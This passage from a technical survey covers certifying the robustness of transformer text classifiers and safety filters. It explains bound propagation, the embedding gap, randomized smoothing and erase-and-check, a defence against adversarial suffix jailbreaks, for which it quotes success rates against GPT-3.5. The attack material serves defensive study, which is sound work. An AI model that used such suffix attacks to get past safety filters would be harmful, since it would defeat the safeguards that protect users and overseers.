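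In the film reviews that Jia and colleagues studied, each word had at most eight substitutes, but the median review still had 10³¹ permitted versions, and one had 10²⁷¹. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, make queries in proportion to the domain's size, because any sequence it skips could be the only violation. A verifier that uses the weights can avoid this by computing bounds for a whole region at once. The simplest such method takes about as much computation as running the model twice.

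A continuous region can make the exact problem harder. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies the largest value that a linear function of one attention head's output can take. If each position has a list of candidate tokens, this maximum can be computed efficiently to any desired accuracy. The algorithm fixes each candidate for the query position (the position from which the head attends) in turn. The other positions then contribute separate terms, as in the shortcut for a single attention layer. But if the vectors vary in boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with two positions. An attention score multiplies two vectors, and when both vary, the corners of their boxes can encode a hard problem about graphs. Ataei also proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a bound within 0.5% of the output's range for every such head whose score varies over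 an interval of length 1.12 to 2.

Verifiers don't need the exact maximum, so they use continuous regions anyway. The shortcut for lists fails at a second attention layer, but a verifier can propagate bounds on a region through any number of layers. The bounds get looser but stay sound.

### Extra inputs and loose bounds

A relaxed proof can fail for a true claim in two ways. The region may contain vectors that violate the claim although no token does, or the verifier may compute a wider range of outputs than the region really produces. A small network separates these problems completely. Suppose that the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings −1 and +1, and that the network computes

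$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = 1 - |x|$. The two tokens, at −1 and 1, both give $f = 0$. Their hull is the interval from −1 to 1, on which $f$ ranges from 0 to 1. If a verifier bounds each ReLU separately, it gets a range of 0 to 1 for each, which bounds $f$ between 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

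The claim "$f$ is at most 0.5" holds for both tokens but fails on the hull, because $f(0) = 1$. This counterexample is spurious because 0 is an unreachable embedding. Running the network at 0 confirms the violation, so removing the counterexample requires a smaller region that excludes 0 rather than a better verifier for the hull.

The claim that $f$ is at least −0.5 is true everywhere on the hull, but the verifier can't prove it because its lower bound on $f$ is −1. No vector in the hull gives $f = -1$, because both ReLUs would have to equal 1, and they do so at opposite ends of the interval. A tighter method of computing bounds would complete the proof without changing the region.

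For an upper bound $U$ over a relaxed region $R$ that contains the set of permitted token sequences $T$, the total slack is the sum of these two parts:

$$U - \max_T f = \underbrace{\big(\max_R f - \max_T f\big)}_{\text{extra inputs}} + \underbrace{\big(U - \max_R f\big)}_{\text{loose bounds}}$$

In the example, extra inputs alone make the upper bound too high by 1, and loose bounds alone make the lower bound too low by 1. In the example with $g$, all the slack of the box comes from extra inputs, since $g$ actually takes the values 0 and 2 there.

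The literature on verifiers deals mostly with loose bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) defines a false alarm as a case where the computed bounds violate the property but the network's actual output does not. Its domain is a ball around a word's embedding, so a verifier with few such false alarms can still produce many spurious counterexamples, which are points in the ball that are not the embedding of any token.

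### When the hull adds no slack

For some functions, the extra inputs in the hull can't raise the maximum. If the output $F(x_1, \dots, x_L)$ is convex in the vector at each position with the other vectors fixed, then $F$ reaches its maximum over the product of hulls at a token sequence. Convex means that the value at a weighted average of points is never more than the same weighted average of the values at those points.

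The proof takes any point in the product and replaces one vector at a time. The vector at position 1 is an average $x_1 = \sum_w \lambda_w \varphi(w)$ of permitted embeddings. With the other positions fixed, convexity gives

$$F(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_L) \le \sum_w \lambda_w\, F(\varphi(w), x_2, \dots, x_L) \le \max_w F(\varphi(w), x_2, \dots, x_L)$$

The second inequality holds because an average cannot exceed its largest member, so some token at position 1 gives a value at least as high as $x_1$ did. We can replace $x_1$ with that token's embedding, then do the same at each remaining position. After $L$ replacements, every position holds a token embedding and $F$ has never decreased. Every point in the product of hulls therefore has a token sequence that scores at least as high, so "$F$ is at most $c$" is true on the hulls exactly when it is true on the tokens.

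The argument requires $F$ to be convex in each position's vector separately, not in all of them jointly. The product $x_1 x_2$ of two numbers meets this condition because it is linear in each factor. For a lower bound, $F$ must instead be concave in each position's vector. Because $1 - |x|$ is concave, relaxing its tokens to the hull left the minimum at 0 and changed only the maximum.

A result of this kind removes slack but doesn't identify the maximum. There are still exponentially many token sequences to search, and the maximum is also at a corner in Ataei's hard cases for boxes.

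The proof also works under a weaker condition, that the value at an average never exceeds the largest of the values at the averaged points. A softmax-weighted average of fixed values meets this condition when only one score varies. In *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi consider such an average, with fixed values $c_j$ and each score varying in its own interval. Write $y_j$ for the exponential of score $j$. If all other scores stay fixed, the output is $(c_j y_j + A)/(y_j + D)$ for constants $A$ and $D$. This ratio is monotone in $y_j$, so moving the score to one end of its interval never lowers the output. Repeating this for each score shows that the maximum lies at a corner of the box of scores. Sorting the values then leaves only $K + 1$ corners to check for $K$ scores, instead of $2^K$.

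A whole transformer does not satisfy the condition, because several of its parts break it:

- **ReLU with a negative weight after it.** ReLU is convex, but a negative weight in the next layer turns it into a concave function, as in $1 - |x|$.
- **A position that attends to itself.** Its score contains the same vector twice. A score of $-x^2$ is −1 at the tokens −1 and +1 but 0 halfway between them.
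- **Normalization.** Rescaling (1,2) and (1,−2) to length 1 gives both a first coordinate of about 0.45. The point halfway between them is (1,0), whose first coordinate is 1.
- **A token that sets both its attention and its value.** The vectors between two tokens can combine the attention of one with the value of the other.

The last of these matters even for a single head with a fixed query. Suppose the head attends to two positions. The first holds a fixed token with score 4 and value 0. The second holds either token A, with score 0 and value 1, or token B, with score 8 and value 0. With token A, softmax gives the second position 1.8% of the attention, so the output is 0.018. With token B, the output is 0. The vector halfway between A and B has score 4 and value 0.5, so it gets half the attention and the output is 0.25. The maximum over the hull is about 0.28, fifteen times the maximum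 over the tokens.

### Interval bounds, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to compute a guaranteed output range. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network, in the same order that the network computes the numbers.

Interval bound propagation starts with the box around the permitted embeddings. A linear layer adds up its inputs with fixed weights, so the upper bound of each output is computed from the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights. If $\mu$ contains the midpoints of the input intervals and $r$ their half-widths, the layer $Wx + b$ produces intervals with midpoints $W\mu + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, applying the function to both ends of an input interval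 gives the ends of the output interval.

Attention needs two further rules, which Jia and colleagues derived. The product of two varying numbers has its extremes among the four products of their ends, and an attention score is a sum of such products. For softmax, the weight of position $c$ is largest when its own score is at the upper end $u_c$ and all other scores are at their lower ends $\ell_j$:

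$$a_c \le \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{\ell_j}}$$

To compute the lower bound, the verifier swaps the roles of the ends. At the last layer, it checks whether the lower end of the required answer's score is higher than the upper end of every other answer's score. If it is, the model gives the required answer throughout the box.

Each rule gives the exact range of its own operation when the inputs vary independently. The bounds are loose because intervals don't record which values occur together. Suppose a head attends to two positions whose scores each lie between 0 and 1 and whose values are both 1. The output is always 1, because attention weights add up to 1. But the softmax rule puts each weight between 0.27 and 0.73, and adding the two intervals gives a range of 0.54 to 1.46.

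Forming the box later avoids some of the overapproximation. Huang and colleagues pass each corner of their hull through the first layer, then take the smallest and largest value of each output. This gives the exact range over the hull if the layer is linear with a nondecreasing activation, because each output then reaches its extremes at corners. For tokens (1,0) and (0,1) and a first layer that computes $g$, this gives exactly 1, while forming the box first gives 0 to 2. Jia and colleagues apply a learned layer to each word vector before forming the box. Training adjusts this layer so that the hull of the substitutes is closer to a box, which leaves fewer extra inputs.

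### Linear bounds for attention

Linear bounds keep some of the information that intervals lose. The verifier stores two linear functions of an earlier layer's values, one bounding the true value from below and one from above, instead of just a lowest and a highest number. For example, on the interval from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) is at most $(1 + x)/2$ and ReLU(−x) is at most $(1 - x)/2$. When the verifier adds these bounds, $x$ cancels and the sum of the ReLUs is at most 1. This proves that $f \ge 0$, which interval bounds could not prove. Linear bounds still cannot prove that $f$ is at most 0.5, because that claim is false on the hull.

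Shi and colleagues developed the first method of this kind for transformers. The main obstacle was multiplication, because an attention score multiplies a query by a key and both vary. If $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$ and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, then neither factor of $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ is negative. Multiplying out gives a plane below the product, and the same step with $(x - l_x)(u_y - y)$ gives a plane above it:

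$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$$

The error of the lower plane is exactly $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$, so it can be as large as the product of the two ranges' widths. Halving both widths divides the worst error by four.

For softmax, the method puts linear bounds on each exponential and adds them up to bound the denominator. It treats the division as multiplication by a reciprocal, and the weighted sum of values as another set of products. Each output of the head then has a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the input vectors. The verifier uses the formula in the table of regions to find the extremes of these functions over the ball.

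Verifiers for simpler networks substitute the bounds backwards, from the output to the input. This is slow in a transformer because every position in an attention layer depends on every other. Shi and colleagues pass the bounds forwards through attention layers and backwards through the rest. On small models trained on Yelp reviews, a fully backward method certified an average radius of 0.947 in about 140 seconds, and the combined method certified 0.946 in 26 seconds. A fully forward method took 12 seconds but certified an average radius of only 0.599.

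They also compared linear bounds with interval bounds on larger classifiers that label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Both methods cover every vector within a certain Euclidean distance of one word's embedding. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the prediction. All figures are averages over ten reviews.

| Layers | Radius from interval bounds | Radius from linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the prediction |
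|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Both methods cover the same kind of ball, so the gap between them is due entirely to loose bounds. Interval bounds lose about three orders of magnitude with each layer. The gap between the linear bounds and the nearest harmful word may also come partly from looseness, which would explain why it grows with depth while the distance to the word barely changes. But some of that gap may be real, since a vector that is not a word could change the prediction at a much shorter distance.

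### Tighter bounds in 2026

Shi and colleagues left out large pretrained models such as BERT because nobody could bound them tightly. Six years later, Liu and colleagues still described transformer verification as at "a very early stage". They improve the bound by using a second plane above the product, $l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y$, which is closer to the product in a different part of the rectangle. Taking the lower plane at each point would give a better bound, but not a linear one, and carrying both planes through every product would make the work grow exponentially. They therefore use a weighted average of the two planes. Any weight between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so an optimizer can adjust the weights for all products at once until the final bound proves the claim.

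They tested this on ten sentiment classifiers, eight with one to six layers and two based on TinyBERT, a compact model with four layers. The certified radii were close to those of the 2020 method for one-layer models and up to 3.6 times as large for six-layer models. The larger radii reflect a tighter relaxation, but all ten models are far smaller than any current chatbot.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi improved the bounds for softmax attention. Earlier methods bound the attention weights and then combine them with the values. The new rule for the corners of a box of scores computes the extreme of the weighted sum in one step. For two positions that both have value 1, it gives exactly 1, while the earlier methods give a range of 0.54 to 1.46. On small image classifiers that tell handwritten zeros from ones, it raised the share of correctly classified images with a certificate from 20.3% to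 77.8% at one size of perturbation.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can give a tighter bound if it knows only the interval of each score and the value bounds. This bound can still be loose. With tokens A and B, the score interval runs from 0 to 8 and the highest value is 1, so the best bound from this information is 0.98, which combines the score of B with the value of A. The maximum is 0.28 over the hull and 0.018 over the tokens. Tightening the bound requires using the fact that a high score and a high value don't occur together.

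Ataei's method does this by introducing variables for the products of attention weights and changes in the tokens. Ataei also explains that methods that bound one operation at a time remain loose, however well tuned, because they add up each operation's worst case, even though there may be no single input that causes them all. The variance inside a normalization step is an extreme example. If a vector of $d$ equal numbers moves by at most $\rho$, its variance can reach $\rho^2/d$. Bounding each coordinate separately gives $(d-1)\rho^2/d$, because it counts the whole movement once for every coordinate. In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, this bound is 767 times the true maximum.

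On all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, Ataei's bounds were tighter than those of CROWN, a standard linear method, typically by a factor of four to twenty. When each vector could move by 0.1% of its length, the median bound exceeded the best value found by about 0.9% of the output's range. When each could move by 1%, the excess was 13.5%. The median time per head rose from 22 seconds with five tokens to 382 seconds with thirteen. The bounds hold over balls around the normalized vectors that each head takes as input, so the results apply to single heads and not to the full computation from text to answer.

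Such methods rely on numerical solvers, whose errors can make a certificate unsound without warning. In a preliminary run, Ataei found that the solver's supposed upper bound was too low in 230 of 60,154 cases. The final method corrects each bound with an explicit allowance for solver error and rounding.

### Splitting down to single tokens

A verifier that can't prove a claim on a region can use branch and bound, which divides the region and tries again on each piece. If it succeeds on every piece, the claim is true of the whole region. For $f(x) = 1 - |x|$, splitting the hull at 0 tightens the interval bounds enough to prove that $f$ is at least −0.5. On the right half, ReLU(−x) is always 0 and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so $f$ lies between 0 and 1. The left half gives the same range.

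No amount of such splitting proves that $f$ is at most 0.5, because some piece always contains the point 0. The verifier has to use the positions of the tokens. If it cuts the hull at −0.6 and 0.6, it can discard the middle piece, which contains no token. On the two outer pieces, $f$ is at most 0.4, which proves the claim for the tokens.

The verifier can get the same effect by splitting the token list $S_i$ into groups and building a new hull or box around each. The vectors between the groups drop out of the domain, which removes extra inputs and tightens the bounds. With the tokens −1 and +1 in separate groups, each region is a single point, and interval bounds give exactly 0 for both.

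This procedure becomes enumeration if the verifier keeps dividing until every group has one token. Two groups at each of ten positions make 1,024 pieces, but single-token groups from a vocabulary of 200,000 entries make about 10⁵³, one for each sequence. The verifier can stop dividing any piece on which it has already proved the claim, so a claim that holds by a wide margin may need only one region, while one that barely holds may require checking almost every sequence separately.

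Splitting embedding space directly can create more cases than enumerating the tokens. Halving the box along all 768 coordinates of a single position in GPT-2 small would produce about 10²³¹ pieces, though that position can hold only about 50,000 tokens. Verifiers therefore look for a few quantities inside the network that cause most of the slack in the bounds, and split those instead. Ataei splits the range of one attention score at a time. On the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, for one prompt and movements of 1%, up to 24 solver runs per head reduced the median gap from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range. The domain remained a ball throughout, so the improvement came only from tighter bounds.

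Some tools for language models search over tokens without relaxing the input. *BEAVER* (2025) starts from one fixed prompt and grows a tree of possible answers token by token, until every unfinished answer is improbable enough. This gives guarantees about the probability of different answers to that prompt, but none about other prompts.

Branch and bound is still slow for attention, even in small models. In tests by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, it took 268 to 395 seconds per case on small attention blocks, while their own method took less than a tenth of a second. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, proved the claim in 125 cases (62.5%) of a vision transformer benchmark. It found no counterexamples and left the rest undecided.

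## What certificates for text models have covered

The first certificates for neural networks that read text appeared in 2019. Jia et al. and Huang et al. each took texts with a known label, such as negative film reviews, and tried to prove that no permitted substitution of words or characters would make the network misclassify them. Most later work has kept this form. The certificates therefore cover neighbourhoods of particular texts, and none covers every text that a network could receive.

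### Swapping every word at once

Jia and colleagues let an attacker replace each word with any of up to eight of its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that keeps antonyms far apart. At test time, they also use a language model to exclude substitutions that would make the text much less plausible. Even small swaps can fool an ordinary classifier. For example, one labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but switched to positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

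Let $S_i$ again be the set of permitted words at position $i$, including the original. For a review of $L$ words with the correct label $y$, a certificate for the classifier $N$ proves that

$$N(w_1, \dots, w_L) = y \quad \text{for every } (w_1, \dots, w_L) \in S_1 \times \dots \times S_L$$

One kind of certificate covers replacing any number of words, including all of them at once, with synonyms from a list. A box in embedding space encloses the allowed words at each position, and interval bounds show that the model's answer stays the same throughout these boxes. The resulting claim about text doesn't cover added or deleted words, changes in word order, or synonyms that aren't on the list.

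The tests used two datasets. In IMDB, the network must label film reviews as positive or negative. In SNLI, it must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker may change only the second sentence. The table gives percentages of test examples.

| Dataset and network | Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
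| | With random substitutions added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| | To tighten the bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | Ordinary | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| | With random substitutions added | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| | To tighten the bounds | 75.0 | 72.7 |

The attack is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidate texts to find one that the network gets wrong. It can miss such a text, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the share of examples that the network gets right in every permitted version, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. For the best IMDB network, the two bounds differ by only 8 of the 1,000 test reviews. For the network trained with random substitutions, the true share could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%.

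The high certified figures depend on training the network to be certifiable. Jia and colleagues added the upper bound on the worst-case error to the training loss. This lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. After training, computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

A certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 reviews means 742 separate universal claims, each about one review. For a new review whose label nobody has checked, the same calculation can prove only that the network's answer stays constant.

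### A limited number of typos

Huang and colleagues limited the number of substitutions to $\delta$. In their word-level tests, the attacker can replace a word with a synonym of the same part of speech from a paraphrase database. In their character-level tests, the attacker can replace a character with an adjacent one on an American keyboard. The discrete claim is that the network correctly labels every version of the sentence with at most $\delta$ permitted substitutions. The relaxation uses the stretched hull at the input and intervals after the first layer.

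The limit sometimes keeps the discrete domain small enough to enumerate. With three substitutions, a test sentence had at most 5,136 word-level versions and 1,436,026 versions with typos, so the researchers could compare an attack with the exact answer. The next table shows their results for up to three typos on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences that the network labels as positive or negative. All figures are percentages of the test set.

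| Training | Correct on the original | Correct under attack | Correct on every permitted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| With random typos added | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Against the attack | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| To tighten the bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Training against the attack made the network good at resisting that attack. But for about half of the test sentences, the network resisted the attack and still failed on some other permitted version of the sentence. For example, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you 've seen them a million times ." changed the network's label from negative to positive, and the attack had not found this change.

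The gap was much smaller in the word-level tests, where the attacker has fewer options. The network trained against the attack got 76.8% right under attack and 74.6% right on every version. The network trained to tighten the bounds got 77.2% and 76.5%. On AG News, a set of news texts, that network got 87.1% right on every version with up to two typos.

The figures in the last column of the table are exact because they come from running every version. Huang and colleagues report that interval bounds certified comparable shares for networks trained to tighten them, using only two passes through the network per sentence. The bounds were very loose for other networks. One remedy was to use word vectors that place synonyms closer together, which shrank the hull and raised the number of examples the bounds could certify by up to 33.2%.

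### The embedding gap

Both 2019 methods start with a list of permitted texts and enlarge it to a region. Researchers who start with a region, such as a ball around one sentence's vector, must then find out which texts it contains. Casadio and colleagues call the resulting mismatch between vectors and meanings the embedding gap. The term covers regions that contain hardly any real sentences and regions that contain a sentence with a different meaning.

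They measured the gap on classifiers that receive one vector for a whole sentence rather than one per token. S-BERT, an existing encoder with 22 million parameters, computes the sentence vector. A small network with 30 inputs and two layers then decides whether the sentence belongs to a critical class. In one dataset, the critical class contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and in the other it contains medical questions. Such a network is meant to filter messages before they reach a chatbot. The proofs cover only the small network, not the encoder, which does most of the language processing.

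The researchers built two main kinds of regions. The first is a cube of fixed size around each sentence's vector. For the second, they generated variants of a sentence, for example with typos, missing words or new wording, and drew a box around the vectors of the sentence and its variants. They rotated the axes first so that the box would fit more tightly. As an extreme case, they drew one box around all sentences in the critical class and shrank it until it excluded the other sentences in the dataset.

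They then measured the share of regions a verifier could prove and the share of newly generated sentences that fell inside any region. The new sentences were 144,500 variants of the questions about machines and 11,209 variants of the medical questions. ERAN is a fast but incomplete verifier, and Marabou is a complete one. A dash means the study gives no Marabou result for those regions.

| Questions | Regions | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New sentences inside |
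|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Cubes reaching 0.005 each way | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Machine | Cubes reaching 0.05 each way | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Machine | Boxes around variants with changed words | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Machine | One large box | 0.00% | – | 50.91% |
| Medical | Cubes reaching 0.005 each way | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical | Cubes reaching 0.05 each way | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
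| Medical | Boxes around reworded variants | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Medical | One large box | 0.00% | – | 37.13% |

The regions that are easiest to verify contain the least text. The 989 small cubes around medical questions contained just 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. ERAN verified nearly all of these cubes, but as claims about text, the proofs add little to running the network on the 989 original questions.

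Boxes around variants offer a better compromise, because they contain at least as many new sentences as the larger cubes and the verifiers can prove more of the boxes. Shape seems to matter as well as size, since the word-change boxes and the larger cubes have similar volumes. Volume alone is a poor guide to how much text a region covers. The word-change boxes together fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ percent of the smallest box around the whole dataset, yet they contain nearly half of the new sentences.

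The last column counts sentences in all the regions, whether or not a verifier proved the region. The figure for new questions about machines is 47.67%, but Marabou proved only 11.69% of the boxes used for that figure, so the share of new sentences in proved boxes could be much lower. The comparison also favours the boxes somewhat, because some of the rules that generated the new sentences also generated the variants used to build the boxes.

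Training the network on worst-case points inside the boxes raised Marabou's success rate from 11.69% to 45.12% for the word-change boxes, and from 61.57% to 82.24% for the reworded medical questions. The choice of verifier matters about as much. For the same trained medical network and boxes, the share of boxes proved ranged from 29.10% with CORA to 88.41% with α,β-CROWN. A low share may therefore reflect a weak verifier rather than mistakes by the network.

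### When the specification is wrong or undefined

A stronger verifier cannot correct a mistake in the specification. In later experiments, Casadio and colleagues had the language model Vicuna reword sentences and asked two people to check whether the original labels still applied. For the dataset of questions about machines, one annotator judged the label wrong in 20% of the 50 rewordings they checked, and the other in 24%. In one case, the original question was whether having emotions would make "you a computer or an actual human", and the reworded question was whether a computer that can feel is a machine or a person. Both annotators considered the meanings similar but agreed that the label no longer applied, since the new question isn't about the chatbot.

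The annotators often disagreed about which labels were wrong, with an agreement score of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. So the correct answer can be uncertain even for real sentences.

Nobody can say what an embedding means if no token sequence produces it, so there is no basis for disputing its label. Researchers who certify a region of embedding space simply assign the same label to every point in it.

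This is harmless if the region is used only to prove a claim about a list of texts. A "wrong" answer at a vector between two permitted words can then prevent certification, but it can't make a certificate false.

These certificates require the same label for every text in the region, so their value depends on how well the rule that produced the list of substitutes preserves the correct label. Casadio and colleagues note that changing "good" to "best" can affect whether one SNLI sentence implies another. When it does, a certificate that requires the old label for the new sentence guarantees an error. Jia and colleagues found a related problem when they considered treating all neighbouring words as one word. Chains of permitted substitutions linked 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, and this group contained both "good" and "bad". They therefore define the substitutes relative to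 the original text and don't allow an attacker to substitute the same word twice.

The harm from a wrong label depends on the class. If a verifier has proved that a model labels everything in a region as dangerous, a harmless sentence in that region leads to an unnecessary refusal, whereas a dangerous sentence in a region certified as safe is accepted. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend certifying only regions for the critical class.

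"Refuse harmful requests" has the same difficulty as "give the correct label", because the right response depends on what the request means. Specifications that concern only the output avoid this difficulty, such as that token X never has the highest probability, or that an answer never contains a particular password. Anyone can check an answer for the password, even if the input was an embedding that no token sequence produces.

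Output properties are also weaker, because whether an answer is right can depend on the question. "No" may be a good answer to "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?", but it is a false answer to "Are you a machine?", and banning the word would not express either requirement.

Some specifications compare a model's outputs and can be stated without knowing what the input means. According to Casadio and colleagues, Welbl and colleagues certified in 2020 that a model does not become more confident when words are removed from its input. This condition makes sense for any list of vectors, since one can remove a vector without interpreting it. Another such specification requires the same answer across a region, though whether the answer should stay the same depends on what the inputs mean.

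### Voting on masked or shortened texts

Another family of certificates, based on randomized smoothing, avoids unreachable embeddings. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. For text, the alteration can be masking or deleting tokens, so every copy is still a token sequence. The certificate applies to the most common answer, not to the answer from a single run of the classifier.

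Suppose that a text has $n$ tokens and that each copy shows $k$ of them, chosen at random, with a mask token in every other position. An attacker replaces $d$ tokens with any tokens at all. If the $k$ visible positions include none of the replaced ones, the classifier receives exactly the same input as before and gives the same answer. The share of the vote for any answer can therefore change by at most

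$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For a 100-token input with 10 tokens visible and three replaced, $\Delta$ is about 0.27. An answer that originally has more than 77.4% of the vote keeps its majority after any three replacements. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, that covers about 10²¹ sequences. The argument doesn't require knowing the classifier's weights.

Random deletion handles insertions as well as the replacements that masking handles. Suppose a program deletes each token independently with probability $p$, and an attacker inserts $d$ tokens. All the inserted tokens disappear with probability $p^d$, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as it would without the attack. An answer that originally had a share $q$ of the vote therefore keeps a share of at least $p^d q$. With $p = 0.9$ and three inserted tokens, an answer needs about 69% of the original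 vote to be guaranteed a majority. With seven inserted tokens, the bound cannot guarantee a majority even for a unanimous answer, because $0.9^7$ is less than one half.

These inequalities are exact, but the vote shares usually have to be estimated from a sample, because there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 visible tokens out of 100. A certificate based on such an estimate is probabilistic, since an unlucky sample can lead to a false certificate. The smoothing methods surveyed by Casadio and colleagues mostly use between 5,000 and about 30,000 samples, with permitted error rates from 0.1% to 5%.

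In return, smoothing works on much larger models, because it only has to run them. The survey lists deterministic certificates for networks with roughly ten thousand to a million parameters, and smoothing certificates for networks with up to about a billion, which is small for a language model in 2026.

### Erasing an attack

A vote protects all answers equally, but a safety filter mainly needs protection in one direction, since attackers want harmful requests to look safe and have little reason to make safe requests look harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this asymmetry in a method called erase-and-check. The method defends against attacks that add tokens to a harmful request, such as a gibberish suffix that gets a chatbot to comply. One such attack, with 20-token suffixes, succeeded against GPT-3.5 in up to 84% of cases.

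The method uses a filter that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on until it has removed $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the method treats the whole prompt as harmful. Suppose the filter flags a request $P$ and an attacker appends a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. One of the versions the filter checks is $P$ itself, so the method is certain to flag the attack.

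For a given request $P$ that the filter flags, the certificate thus covers the domain

$$\{\,P + \alpha : |\alpha| \le d\,\}$$

With a 200,000-token vocabulary and $d = 20$, this domain has about 10¹⁰⁶ members, but the method runs the filter only 21 times. This is enough because erase-and-check changes the system so that its response to every attacked prompt depends on running the filter on the original request.

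The same argument works if an attacker inserts one block of tokens anywhere in the prompt or scatters single tokens throughout it, but the number of versions grows quickly. The counts below are for a prompt of 40 tokens, including the attack, with up to 20 tokens erased.

| Attack | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Suffix | 21 |
| One inserted block | 611 |
| Scattered tokens | About 620 billion |

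To find the certified accuracy, Kumar and colleagues only had to run the filter on harmful requests without any attack, which they took from a collection called AdvBench. One of the two filters they built, a small classifier based on DistilBERT and trained partly on examples from AdvBench, flagged 100% of the requests. The guarantee is deterministic, so the method is certain to flag every one of these requests if the added suffix has at most $d$ tokens.

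The second filter was the language model Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts. It flagged 92% of the requests. Its answers vary at random, so the guarantee is probabilistic. The method flags an attacked request with at least the probability that the filter flags the original. The 92% is an estimate from 60,000 samples, with an error of less than one percentage point at 99.9% confidence.

A filter that flagged everything would also have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the certificate is only useful if safe prompts get through. Each erased version is another chance for a false alarm. "How do I kill a process on my computer?" is an ordinary question, but it looks worse when shortened to "How do I kill". To reduce such errors, Kumar and colleagues trained the DistilBERT filter on shortened versions of safe prompts too. In tests that erased up to 20 tokens from the end, the method correctly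 labelled 98% of safe prompts with DistilBERT and 97% with Llama 2, but no certificate guarantees these rates.

The guarantee for a request also doesn't carry over if an attacker rewords it, because the reworded request is a new $P$, which the filter may or may not flag. The certificate covers only the filter's label, so it doesn't limit what the chatbot writes in response to prompts that the filter lets through.

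### From token edits to character edits

Erase-and-check treats a prompt as a list of tokens, so its guarantee has a small gap when attackers type text, because a tokenizer can merge the end of a request with the start of a suffix. If a request ends with a full stop and the suffix begins with two more, the tokenizer may produce a single token for all three. Erasing whole tokens then removes all three full stops or none, so the filter never checks the original request. A missing full stop will rarely change the filter's decision, but a strict guarantee for text would need to account for such merges, for example by erasing characters instead of tokens.

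Certificates can also measure the whole attack in characters. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. Let $m(x)$ be the margin by which the score of the required answer exceeds that of its best rival on the string $x$. Suppose that someone has proved that a single edit to any string changes this margin by at most $G$. After $e$ edits, the margin is then at least

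$$m(x) - eG$$

and the answer stays the same as long as $e < m(x)/G$. With a margin of 2.4 and $G = 0.5$, the certificate covers every string within four edits. It is deterministic, and it includes insertions and deletions, which the 2019 certificates leave out.

Proving a useful value of $G$ is hard. The bound has to hold for every string that can occur between the original and the attacked text, so one very sensitive string can make $G$ too large to be useful. Tokenization makes this worse, because a single typo can split a familiar word into several rare tokens and change several input vectors at once. The typo certificates of Huang and colleagues avoid both problems, because their network takes characters as input and their bounds only have to hold near one sentence.

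## How soft prompts use embeddings that no token has

Researchers can feed an unreachable embedding to a model and observe how the model responds, even though nobody can say what the embedding means. Most such experiments use soft prompts, which consist of vectors set by an optimizer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts them with hard prompts, which are ordinary text, and notes that a soft prompt need not correspond to any hard prompt.

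### Training the input instead of the weights

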